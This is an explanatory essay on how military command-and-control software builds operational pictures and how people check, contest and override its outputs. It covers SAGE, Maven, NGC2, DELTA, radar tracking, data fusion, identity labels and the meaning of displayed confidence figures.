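# Human oversight of machine-built operational pictures in military command and control

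## The operational picture and the software that builds it

Command and control is a commander's direction of military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that make it possible. Commanders seldom see more than a fraction of their own forces directly, let alone an opponent's, so they work from an operational picture. This is a shared display, usually a map, of where forces, contacts and events are believed to be. Armed services also call it the situational picture or the common operating picture. It may appear on a headquarters wall, a warship's console or a soldier's tablet.

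An operational picture starts with contact reports. Each report states that a person or sensor has detected something at a given place and time, and includes whatever the sender knows of its kind and identity. Successive detections of one object form a track, a running estimate of its position and movement. Each track has an identity label, such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. When several sources report on the same object, people or software combine the reports into one estimate, a step called fusion.

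Several kinds of staff work at the displays. Sensor operators run the radars, sonars and cameras and judge whether a return is real. Identification officers work out what each track is, using its behaviour and radio signals, filed flight plans or shipping schedules, and intelligence. A watch officer runs the room for a shift, settles disagreements and decides what is worth the commander's attention. The commander decides what the forces will do. Titles vary between services, and on a small ship one person may hold two of these jobs.

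### One ship, from radar echo to forecast

The US Coast Guard plans a system that would follow ships in roughly this way. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, describes Coastal Sentinel, a project to link the service's existing sensors into one network. Its first phase is due to begin at San Diego in fiscal 2027. The Coast Guard promises its crews a shared, real-time map that "cuts out the clutter, spots threats instantly". Deciding what counts as clutter or a threat takes judgement, and an invented example shows how many such judgements software makes.

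Suppose an unreported ship is 20 nautical miles off the coast. A shore radar sends out a pulse and receives echoes from the ship, waves, rain and birds. The first step in detection is for software to discard any echo below a threshold. A small wooden boat in a rough sea may never pass the threshold, and nobody at a console will know that its echo was discarded.

Some seconds later the antenna comes round again. Software decides whether the new echo comes from the same object as the last one by comparing the echo's position with where the object should be by now. If the positions match, the software joins the echoes into a track with a position, a course and a speed. When two ships pass close to each other, the software can assign each ship's echoes to the other's track.

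The software also receives the names and positions that merchant ships broadcast by radio. One broadcast, from a vessel calling itself a trawler, gives a position 600 metres from the radar track. The software has to determine whether the broadcast and the track belong to the same ship. If it merges them, the track takes the trawler's name. If the broadcast was false, the ship on radar now has the wrong name. If it came from a second boat, the name is also wrong, and the second boat no longer appears on the map.

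A drone passes overhead and films the ship. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, classes it as a patrol vessel. This conflicts with the description "trawler", so a rule has to determine which source takes precedence and whether the identity label should change from unknown to hostile. An identification officer may make that decision or only confirm the software's proposal.

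Other software then determines which screens show the track, in what colour, and whether an alarm sounds. The commander may see the ship only as a single red symbol, with no sign of the 600-metre gap or the disagreement between two sources. Whether anyone can recover that information depends on provenance, the record of which sources and processing steps produced an item on the display.

Finally, the watch officer asks where the ship will be in six hours. This is a forecasting query, a question to the system about a future state. At 14 knots the ship will cover 84 nautical miles, but to predict its direction the software has to assume that the ship will hold its course, follow a shipping lane, or make for a port. Even if the ship does hold its course, an error of five degrees in the estimated course puts the predicted position about seven miles off to one side. If the officer typed the question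 in ordinary language, the software also has to determine which track "the ship" refers to.

Each step uses the output of the one before it, so a mistaken merger in the third step produces a high-confidence forecast for the wrong vessel in the last.

### SAGE

Computers have drawn pictures of this kind since the 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for help with air defence, which led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. A history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the project, quotes the 1953 memo that set out the design. Radars would feed digital computers, which would detect and track aircraft, form "a complete air situation" and guide weapons. The first production computer went into operation in New Jersey on July 1, 1958. At full deployment in 1963, the network had 24 direction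 centres, each responsible for a sector of airspace, and three combat centres above them.

In *Sage*, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three engineers who worked on the system, write that the computer converted data from many radars into one frame of reference, calculated the position and velocity of every aircraft and refreshed the displays every two and a half seconds. More than a hundred Air Force personnel in each centre sat at consoles, in separate rooms for radar inputs, surveillance, identification, weapons control and command. The paper lists aircraft identification among the "tactical judgments" that required a human operator. To record an identification, operators pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and assigned it an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

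Operators could therefore change the shared picture, within limits that the program set. A small tube on the console could display why the computer had rejected an operator's action. New data also took time to spread. Everett and colleagues reported that the system responded to many functions in several seconds, but that others took several minutes to affect the whole system. An operator who corrected something at one console could not assume that everyone else already saw the correction.

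### The Maven Smart System

In the Maven Smart System, now the most widely used display of this kind in the US military, software also proposes what an object is, and a person reviews the proposal. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

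The user sees a map. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each object they detect. Within the same program, the user can select a detected object as a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the outcome. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March 2026 demonstration that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS heard from industry that the number has risen significantly since. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains as sources alongside the imagery.

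Large language models let users query the operational picture in plain language. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions and receives information and proposed courses of action. This capability was only planned at the time, but by March 2026 Palantir was saying that users could query detections from outside AI systems in the same way. Anthropic's model Claude supplied the language functions. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and CSIS found it unclear which models would replace Claude. Users could find such a change hard to notice, because the map and the query box may stay the same while a different model writes the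 answers.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since October 1, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to give their authorised personnel accounts. Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Training has had to catch up, and in March the Army was still developing a standard course for operators, planned to last eight hours (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

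On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) notes, citing Palantir, that an older Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had held that status since 2023. In his memo, Feinberg moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, set a deadline of the end of September, and promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

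The public evidence is mostly about speed. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that, because people validate the AI's labels, the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be right, but figures on strikes and staffing cannot establish it. Judging rigour would require knowing how often the labels were wrong and how often the people reviewing them noticed.

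### Next Generation Command and Control, and Ukraine's DELTA

The US Army is also building its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Army's announcement, *Army leaders* (2026), describes it as a replacement for older systems that each handled one function, such as artillery fire, logistics or airspace. NGC2 is more of an assembly of different companies' products than Maven, which grew from a single program. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that it brings together more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface built around the defence company Anduril's Lattice software.

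In July 2026 the Army tested the prototype for ten days at Fort Irwin, California, in an exercise with about 10,000 participants. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division was one of two testing it, called it "functional but not optimized", as Terrill (2026) reported in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Soldiers can check the screen against a whiteboard map if they fill in the map from radio calls, but not if they copy it from the screen.

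Axios also reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators were still determining whether anyone had compromised it. This is sensible security practice, but it is also another point at which software determines what is available to the picture's users.

The Army has declared NGC2 ready to expand to more units and has requested $4 billion for it in fiscal 2027, though officials told DefenseScoop that some parts might not move forward (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026). The commander responsible for fielding the system says the pace will depend on available money (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

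Ukraine uses a comparable system, DELTA, in a war of national defence. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, trace how DELTA grew from a simple digital map into a cloud-based system for the whole Ukrainian military. One of its applications, Avengers, automatically detects enemy equipment across thousands of simultaneous video streams. Another, Vezha, processes drone footage so that analysts can identify and classify what it shows. At a NATO trial in July 2024, DELTA proved compatible with 15 command-and-control systems from ten countries. Matei and Reed treat this as DELTA's most significant validation, and it is important for an alliance. However, compatibility lets incorrect tracks pass from one country's screen to another's as easily as correct ones.

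### Decision support, and three powers over the picture

Maven, NGC2 and DELTA are, in the uses described here, decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The public often confuses the two. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that, after Stanley's demonstration, viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. The distinction is sound, but when a person decides to order a strike through Maven, software may have supplied the position and label of the object to be struck. How much that decision is worth depends partly on which of three separate things the person can do about the picture.

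Checking a machine output means comparing it with evidence that does not depend on it. If the ship off the coast is now labelled hostile, the watch officer can check the label by sending a patrol aircraft and having the crew describe what they see. Consulting a second display is not a check if both displays draw on the same fused track. Some checks cover only part of an output. For example, an analyst who studies the video behind one of Maven's yellow boxes can test the label, but not the coordinates that came with the video.

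Contesting an output means disputing it so that others review the shared picture and correct it if it is wrong. For example, when the aircrew report nets and a fishing crew on deck, the identification officer challenges the "hostile" label. Whoever has authority over the track reviews the label and changes it to "neutral", and the change appears on every screen, including those of the neighbouring headquarters. An officer who stops believing the label but tells no one has not contested it, and the next shift will still see the red symbol.

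To override is to stop or replace a machine output, or the action that would follow from it. For example, if the software recommends an interception, the watch officer can override it by cancelling the order before the patrol boat sails. The officer can do this without knowing whether the software's label is right, and the label may well stay on the map afterwards.

A person can have some of these powers without the others, usually because there is too little time. The intervention window is the time between when a person learns of a machine output and when nobody can stop its consequences. If the patrol aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach the ship and the window is ten minutes, the watch officer is authorized to check the label but cannot do so in time. The officer can still override the label, but only without checking it first.

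## How sensor returns become labelled contacts on a display

A radar echo seldom shows what produced it. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, calls detections "anonymous" because, to a first approximation, they all look alike, so software must group them largely by where the radar measured them. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1940s and have settled on the steps that built the ship's track in the earlier example. The software repeats these steps on every sweep. The identity label is based on further evidence, but the software attaches it to the track, so if the track later jumps to a different aircraft, the label moves with it.

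### Deciding that something is there

A radar receiver picks up noise even when the sky is empty, so the radar reports a detection only when the signal exceeds a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold has to trade missed objects against false detections. Suppose a radar divides its view into a million cells, each a combination of range and direction. If noise exceeds the threshold once in a million cells, the radar produces about one false detection per sweep. In a standard textbook model of an aircraft whose echo fluctuates between sweeps, a target with an average echo 20 times as strong as the noise then passes the threshold on 52% of sweeps. Lowering the threshold until noise exceeds it once in 10,000 cells raises that to 64%, but also increases false detections to about 100 per sweep.

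An echo that falls below the threshold is usually permanently lost. Newman and Mitzel (2013) argue for fusing sensor data as close as possible to the raw feed, because the data reduction in older systems loses information. If two radars each receive a faint echo from the same spot and discard it, later fusion cannot combine the two echoes, even though together they might have been convincing evidence of an object. As a partial remedy, Bath describes lowering one sensor's threshold when another sensor already tracks the object, because following a known object tolerates more false alarms than starting a new track does.

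### Prediction, gating and the Kalman filter

Most trackers predict with the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, or with one of its descendants. For every track, the filter stores an estimate of position and velocity and the uncertainty in both. Between sweeps, it moves the position forward along the estimated velocity and widens the uncertainty, since the aircraft may have turned or changed speed. When an echo arrives, the filter averages the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to the more precise one.

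Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is at a range of 10.0 km, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 300 m. If errors follow a bell curve, the true range lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. The radar then measures the range as 10.6 km, with a standard deviation of 400 m.

Before using the measurement, the software applies a gate, a test of whether the echo is close enough to the prediction to have come from this aircraft. The echo and the prediction differ by 600 m. Both contain errors, so differences of this kind have a standard deviation of √(300² + 400²), or 500 m, and this one is 1.2 standard deviations. *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) describes the usual test, which compares the square of that number with a limit from the chi-square distribution. A gate that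 should admit 99% of genuine echoes has a limit of 6.63, which corresponds to about 1.3 km either side of the prediction. The square here is 1.44, so the echo passes.

The filter now calculates the gain, which is the fraction of the 600 m difference by which it will move the estimate:

- Gain = 300² ÷ (300² + 400²) = 0.36
- New range = 10.0 + 0.36 × (10.6 − 10.0) = 10.216 km
- New standard deviation = 300 × √(1 − 0.36) = 240 m

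The result is closer to the prediction than to the measurement because the prediction was more precise, and the result is more precise than either. A real tracker does the same calculation with matrices so that it can handle position and velocity in three dimensions at once. McMillan and Lim (1990) give the full equations in *Data Association Algorithms for Multiple Target Tracking*, a Canadian defence research report.

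An echo outside every gate may be the first sign of a new object or just noise. The software typically opens a tentative track and confirms it only if more echoes follow, for example on three of the next five sweeps. An aircraft that turns hard enough can also leave its own gate. Its echo then starts a second track, while the first continues along the old course even though the aircraft is no longer there.

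When echoes stop arriving, the software "coasts" the track for a while before deleting it. The symbol keeps moving along the last estimated course, although no sensor currently detects the object. If the speed estimate is wrong by 10 metres per second, it adds 600 metres of position error in a minute. Unless the display marks coasting tracks, an operator cannot tell predicted positions from observed ones.

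### When two contacts cross

Association is easy while aircraft are far apart. Suppose an airliner (track 101, labelled neutral) and a fighter (track 102, labelled hostile) approach the same point. The filter predicts ranges of 10.0 km for track 101 and 10.4 km for track 102, with the same errors as before. The radar returns echoes at 10.1 and 10.3 km, and both fall within both tracks' gates.

The obvious pairing assigns the 10.1 km echo to track 101 and the 10.3 km echo to track 102, which leaves each echo 100 m from its prediction. The crossed pairing leaves each 300 m away. If each aircraft produced exactly one echo and nothing else favours either pairing, then under the bell curve the obvious pairing is about 1.4 times as likely as the crossed one (58% against 42%).

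A nearest-neighbour tracker chooses the 58% pairing and keeps no record of the other. McMillan and Lim warn that such a tracker is unlikely to recover from a wrong assignment, because each bad update leads to a bad prediction for the next sweep. If the crossed pairing was the true one, the neutral label now follows the fighter and the hostile label follows the airliner. Bath explains that a crew that fires at the hostile track then sends its missile to the wrong aircraft, and nobody engages the real attacker because its track carries a neutral label.

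On the display, two symbols have met and separated. Their numbers, colours and labels are unchanged, both move smoothly, and the 42% is not shown. A second radar would only confirm that there is an aircraft where each symbol shows one. To find the error, a watch officer would need evidence of which aircraft is which, such as a visual sighting or a fresh transponder reply.

Designers can reduce swaps by accepting only echoes very close to a track's expected path. According to Bath, this creates a different fault, the dual track, in which one aircraft appears as two. Dual tracks are less dangerous than swaps, though a crew may launch two salvos when one is enough. They also wear down operators' trust in the picture, since operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there.

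Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with a weighted sum of all the echoes that might belong to it, rather than choosing one pairing (*State Estimation*, 2026). In the example, it moves track 101 to 10.07 km and track 102 to 10.33 km, so the gap between them shrinks from 400 m to about 270 m. The aircraft may be much farther apart than that. Blom and Bloem (2000), in *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence*, note that the method handles false echoes and missed detections well but tends to merge neighbouring tracks.

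### Keeping several explanations alive

In 1979, Donald Reid, an engineer at the aerospace company Lockheed, published another approach, the multiple-hypothesis tracker. It postpones the decision by keeping both pairings as rival hypotheses and running separate filters for each until later sweeps show which predicts better. Brekke and Chitre (2018) call the method a milestone because it calculates a probability for every feasible assignment of echoes to objects.

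At each sweep, the tracker multiplies a hypothesis's previous probability by a factor for each echo and each known track without an echo. For an echo assigned to a known track, the factor combines the chance of detecting an aircraft with a measure of how close the echo fell to the track's predicted position. For a known track without an echo, the factor is the chance of a missed detection. For an echo classed as a false alarm or a new aircraft, it is the density of false alarms or new aircraft, respectively, that the designers expect. The tracker then rescales the hypotheses' probabilities so that they add up to one.

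If the echoes on the next sweep fit the crossed pairing four times as well as the obvious one, the probability of the crossed pairing rises from 42% to 74%. Another such sweep raises it to 92%. The software can then correct its earlier pairing and reassign each aircraft its own track history. A nearest-neighbour tracker can't make this correction because it has already discarded the crossed pairing.

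This method can require a lot of computation. In an example from McMillan and Lim, two known targets and three new measurements allow 28 hypotheses after one sweep. The number can grow exponentially in dense traffic, so trackers in practical use split distant groups of aircraft into separate problems, merge similar hypotheses and delete unlikely ones. If the software deletes the true hypothesis, later evidence cannot restore it. There are also cases the method cannot resolve even in principle. If two aircraft fly side by side for several minutes and then separate, both ways of matching the earlier tracks to the later ones may fit the echoes equally well, and waiting longer will not help.

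McMillan and Lim point out that someone may have to act before a multiple-hypothesis tracker has a single best answer, and suggest that the tracker then supply the most probable hypothesis so far. This is reasonable, but the software may then hold several incompatible pictures while the operator sees only one.

In an interview (Chong and Reid, 2024, *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking*), Reid recalls that he never had a complete tracking program, only enough code on punched cards to produce his paper's figures. He left the field soon afterwards. Others turned the idea into working systems, and engineers are still extending it. Lecture slides by Coraluppi (2024) describe "context-aware" tracking, which can use normal patterns of activity, constraints on movement and partial knowledge of what a target is trying to do, such as avoid detection. This knowledge should improve many assignments of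 echoes to targets, but it can also mislead anyone reading the display. If the software assigned echoes to a boat on the assumption that the boat was avoiding detection, the resulting evasive-looking track is poor evidence that it was.

### Fusion across ships and aircraft

Hills block a ship's radar and distant echoes fade, so no single ship can detect everything. Combining radars from several ships fills some of these gaps and also improves accuracy. A radar can measure range to within about 20 feet, according to Bath, but it measures direction much less precisely, so the region where the target may be is thin in one dimension and wide in the other two. A second radar at a different angle to the target produces a region with a different orientation, and the overlap can be ten or more times smaller than either region. This works only if the software has the precise shape of both regions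 and the radars use the same north reference and consistent ship positions. If the north references or positions don't match, one aircraft can again appear as two.

On Link 11 and Link 16, two widely used military data links, the unit with the best track of an object takes "reporting responsibility" and sends its version to everyone else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014) says that rules and matching algorithms choose the unit, and a human coordinator deals with conflicts. This arrangement saves radio capacity. Bath counts roughly six position and velocity figures and a single index of accuracy per message, whereas a full description of a track's errors would bring the total to 33 numbers. The recipient therefore learns whether a track is good or poor, but not in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

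The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability sends the measurements instead. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how every ship receives every radar's measurements and separately calculates the same composite track, weighting each measurement by its accuracy. If one ship's radar loses the target, the track continues on data from the others. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, calls the concept a cornerstone of the Aegis combat system. Sharing measurements also spreads mistakes, and a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, so the designers added processing to remove false tracks.

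Messages also arrive late or not at all. Bath calculates that when measurements are inaccurate, a track that the user must project forward 14 seconds has about three times the position uncertainty of one projected two seconds. When measurements are accurate, it has five times the uncertainty, so a slow network removes some of the benefit of better radars.

### Counting the same report twice

After one update, the aircraft in the earlier example was at 10.216 km, with a standard deviation of 240 m. Suppose that the report of 10.6 km now arrives again, because a patrol aircraft received it and either used it in its own track and passed the result on, or relayed it under its own name. If the software treats the report as new, it calculates a gain of 0.26, moves the estimate to 10.318 km and cuts the standard deviation to about 206 m. The track then looks more precise, even though the repeated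 report added no information.

If the aircraft was at 10.0 km, the estimate that counts the report once is wrong by 216 m, less than its standard deviation. The double-counted estimate is wrong by 318 m, about one and a half times its standard deviation. After counting the same report ten times, the software would place the aircraft at 10.51 km with a standard deviation of 117 m, and the true position would be more than four standard deviations away. The gate shrinks along with the stated uncertainty, so the software also becomes more likely to reject the correct echo.

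Engineers call counting the same measurement more than once "data incest", and the simplest defence is to give every measurement an identifier and discard repeats. This fails once another unit has combined the measurement with others into a track, because the recipient gets only the track. Reporting responsibility avoids the problem by having only one unit report each track, but the other units' information about that track goes unused. In a tree-shaped network, software can record what two units have already shared and subtract it before fusing their estimates. Reinhardt (2012) notes that loops in the network can make the shared part impossible to separate out. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, propose an algorithm that keeps track of such dependencies without a central computer. However, Noack (2015) writes that keeping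 track of them often demands an unacceptable amount of processing and memory.

A system that cannot tell what two estimates have in common can still avoid overconfidence. Covariance intersection, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends for this case, combines two estimates according to the rule

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, σ is the result and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary method adds the two terms at full strength, as though each contained entirely separate information. Here the weights must add up to one, so the same information cannot count twice.

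In the range example, the best choice of w puts all the weight on the existing estimate, so the repeated report leaves the standard deviation at 240 m. Covariance intersection would also leave it at 240 m after a new, independent report of the same quality, which would have justified reducing it to 206 m. The method does better when two sensors are each precise in a different direction. Its guarantee also depends on the inputs, because if one of the original estimates understates its error, the combined estimate may too.

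*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* discusses "conservativeness" as a way to express confidence in an estimate's stated uncertainty. Roughly, an estimate is conservative if its stated precision is no greater than its actual precision. Forsling (2023), in *Track Fusion Design in Decentralized Target Tracking*, therefore scores fusion methods on two measures, one for tracking performance and one for how well they assess their own uncertainty. Buyers of these systems should want both, because a fusion method can have small average errors and still mislead a commander about how large the error might be in a given case.

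### The JDL levels, and where image detectors fit

Engineers often describe this work by levels. In the late 1980s the Data Fusion Subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a group of US government and outside experts, created a model that sorts fusion problems by what the software estimates. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, several of whom helped create or revise the model, give the current version in *Evolution of the JDL Model* (2023). Level 0 covers signals, such as whether an echo is real. Level 1 covers individual objects, including their position and type. Level 2 covers relationships, such as whether three ships are sailing as a group. Level 3 covers possible courses of action and their outcomes. Level 4 covers the system itself, such as whether its radars are still aligned.

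Steinberg and colleagues are frank about the model's authority: "We made it up." They insist that data may flow between its numbered levels in any direction. Knowing that a ship belongs to a convoy can help to classify it, and a ship's type can help to show that there is a convoy. This makes the picture harder for a person to check, because a Level 1 label cannot independently confirm a Level 2 conclusion that helped to produce it.

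Learned image detectors, such as those in Maven and DELTA, work at the lowest levels. A detector draws boxes on a video frame, each typically with a category and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards boxes below a chosen score, much as a radar discards weak echoes. It then uses the camera's position and pointing direction to convert each remaining box's place in the image to a place on the map. A half-degree error in the pointing direction shifts the plotted position of an object 10 km away by about 87 m. The box can then go through the same gates, association and filters as a radar echo.

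Unlike an echo, an image detection comes with a category from the start, which can help association. In the crossing example, a camera that could distinguish the airliner from the fighter would probably prevent the swap. But if the tracker uses the category to decide which detections belong together, a wrong category can also damage the track.

Some machine-learning systems skip the intermediate stages. Steinberg and colleagues observe that such systems can infer a situation directly from measurements. A model might label a stretch of video "convoy forming" without producing tracks for the individual vehicles. This may be more accurate than a chain of separate steps because no information is lost between steps, but it leaves an analyst with fewer intermediate results to inspect.

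### How a track gets its identity label

Position and speed are rarely enough to identify who is flying an aircraft. *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a guidebook from the defence company Northrop Grumman, lists the information that military data links carry: radar, sonar, transponder replies, electronic warfare, visual observation and units' reports of their own positions.

Transponder replies are usually the quickest evidence of a contact's identity. An Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid military reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, although an opponent may imitate one. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer because of a fault or a wrong setting, a force that flies 500 sorties a day will have ten on which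 the aircraft is silent. Civilian aircraft do not answer the military question, so operators cannot use silence to tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner. A genuine reply can also be assigned to the wrong track, and a reply from another aircraft probably misled the crew of the USS Vincennes before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Flight profile means speed, height, climb or descent, and position relative to air routes. An aircraft at 35,000 feet on a published airway is probably civilian, but a military transport can fly the same route, and an airliner that has just taken off is neither high nor fast. Emissions are the radio and radar signals an aircraft sends out. Analysts compare a radar's frequency and pulse pattern with a library of known types. But a receiver often measures only a signal's direction, so when two aircraft are on the same bearing, it is unclear which one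 sent the signal.

A track's origin is the place where the track began. An aircraft that took off from a hostile airfield is more suspicious than one from a civilian airport, provided that the track has followed the same aircraft throughout. If the software swaps the tracks of two aircraft, each is shown with the other's origin. After a gap in coverage, the software may open a new track in mid-air, and an ordinary flight then seems to have no departure point. One tracking error can corrupt both origin and flight profile, so the two are not independent evidence.

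Rules turn this evidence into a label. In the Cooperative Engagement Capability, an operator at one controlling unit can enter an identification "doctrine", a set of rules that uses IFF replies, speed and position relative to borders and airways. Every unit in the network then applies the same rules. This prevents two ships from giving one aircraft different labels just because they use different rules. But a rule change at one console can turn symbols from yellow to red across the fleet without any new observation of the aircraft. An officer who wants to know why a track is labelled hostile needs to see the rule as well as the sensor data.

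### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

Suppose 2 of every 100 tracks in an area are hostile. A classifier correctly labels 95% of hostile tracks as hostile, but also gives that label to 5% of the others. Among 10,000 tracks, 200 are hostile, and the classifier labels 190 of them correctly. It also labels 490 of the 9,800 others as hostile. So 190 of the 680 hostile labels, or about 28%, are correct.

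The classifier mislabels only a small share of harmless tracks and correctly labels most hostile ones. But harmless tracks are so much more common that its false hostile labels outnumber the correct ones, even though it has not malfunctioned. In a different area, where 20 of every 100 tracks are hostile, the same classifier's hostile labels would be right 83% of the time. The chance that a hostile label is right therefore depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the software, and that mix changes when a fishing season opens or a war begins.

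A second, equally accurate source can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first source's. It would confirm about 180 of the 190 correct labels and only about 25 of the 490 wrong ones, so when both sources label a track hostile, they would be right about 88% of the time. If the second source just copies the first, it confirms all 680 labels, and the figure stays at 28%.

Real sources are often only partly independent. Two detectors may have learned from the same images, or two headquarters may have read the same intelligence report. If the second source copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, they are right only 42% of the time when they agree.

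| Evidence behind the hostile label | Hostile tracks with the label | Other tracks with the label | Label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Plus a copy of that source | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Plus a source that copies it half the time | 185 | 257 | 42% |
| Plus an independent source | 180 | 25 | 88% |

*Results for 10,000 tracks, of which 200 are hostile.*

The double counting in the range example can also happen with identity, especially in video, because one camera supplies many frames per second. If a detector mistakes a trawler's crane for a gun in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, since the frames show the same crane from nearly the same angle. Software that counted five such frames as independent sources would raise the probability from 28% to 99.998%.

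### What a displayed confidence figure means

If a display shows only "95%" beside a track, the operator has to guess whether the number describes the track's position, its history or its label.

For position, the figure is the likely error in the estimate if the software's assumptions about sensor errors and movement are correct and every echo in the track came from one object. The filter derives the figure from those assumptions. In the range example, it calculated the standard deviation of 240 m entirely from the input standard deviations of 300 m and 400 m. If the radar had measured 11.2 km, twice as far from the prediction and close to the edge of the gate, a basic Kalman filter would still have reported 240 m. The position figure also contains no information about identity, so it can be accurate to within a few metres for an aircraft whose owner is unknown.

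A neural network can give images a score of 0.95 without being right about 95% of them. Checking the score requires collecting many outputs scored near 0.95 and counting how many were correct. If about 95% were, the score is calibrated, but only for objects, cameras, weather and traffic like those in the test. Suppose half the tracks in the test were hostile. For the classifier from the last example, 95% of hostile labels would then be correct, and a display could accurately show that figure during the test. In the area where 2 tracks in 100 are hostile, the same label would be correct only 28% of the time, but the display would still show 95%.

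Even a well-calibrated confidence figure for identity usually assumes that the track is still following the same aircraft. Suppose two independent sources have labelled track 102 hostile, and the label has an 88% chance of being right. The track then crosses an airliner's, and the software keeps the pairing of returns with tracks that was 58% likely. The chance that the symbol now sits on a hostile aircraft is 58% of 88%, or about 51%. If the software stores the label's confidence separately from the pairing, the display will still show 88%.

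An officer could discover this from the track's history. Operators of the Cooperative Engagement Capability can display which sensors contribute to a track, how it has moved and which identification rules are in force. From this information, the officer could see that the two aircraft crossed paths, when the last transponder reply came, and whether that was before or after they met.

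## How prediction software answers questions about what comes next

A track shows where a ship or aircraft is now. Commanders also ask about the future, and software can answer some of their questions much more easily than others. They may want to know where a ship will be at six o'clock, whether the activity at a port is unusual, whether an enemy platoon means to attack, or who will hold a valley in a month.

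*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates predictions that rest on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of what people will choose to do. Many military questions involve both. For example, a ship's future position depends on how far its engines can take it and which direction its captain chooses.

| Question | Usual method | Data it needs | Test it can face |
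|---|---|---|---|
| Where will a contact be? | Extrapolate the track, then favour routes that earlier traffic took | Position, speed, years of past routes | Compare with the later position, many times a day |
| What is abnormal? | Compare new observations with a baseline | Long, regular observation of the same place | Investigate the alerts, and some places without alerts |
| What does an opponent intend? | Infer goals from behaviour and search through moves and countermoves | Both sides' positions and strength, terrain, the opponent's habits | Compare with what the opponent does next |
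| How will a campaign unfold? | Simulate many combinations of both sides' options | All of the above, plus supplies and rules for who wins each fight | One outcome per campaign |

### Where a contact will be

Extrapolation starts with what a ship can physically do. A ship with a top speed of 15 knots lies within 30 nautical miles of its last known position after two hours, and within 90 after six. Area grows with the square of distance, so the search region grows ninefold, from about 2,800 square nautical miles to about 25,400. If the searchers can assume that the ship will stay within 30 degrees of its present course, they need to search only a sixth of that area.

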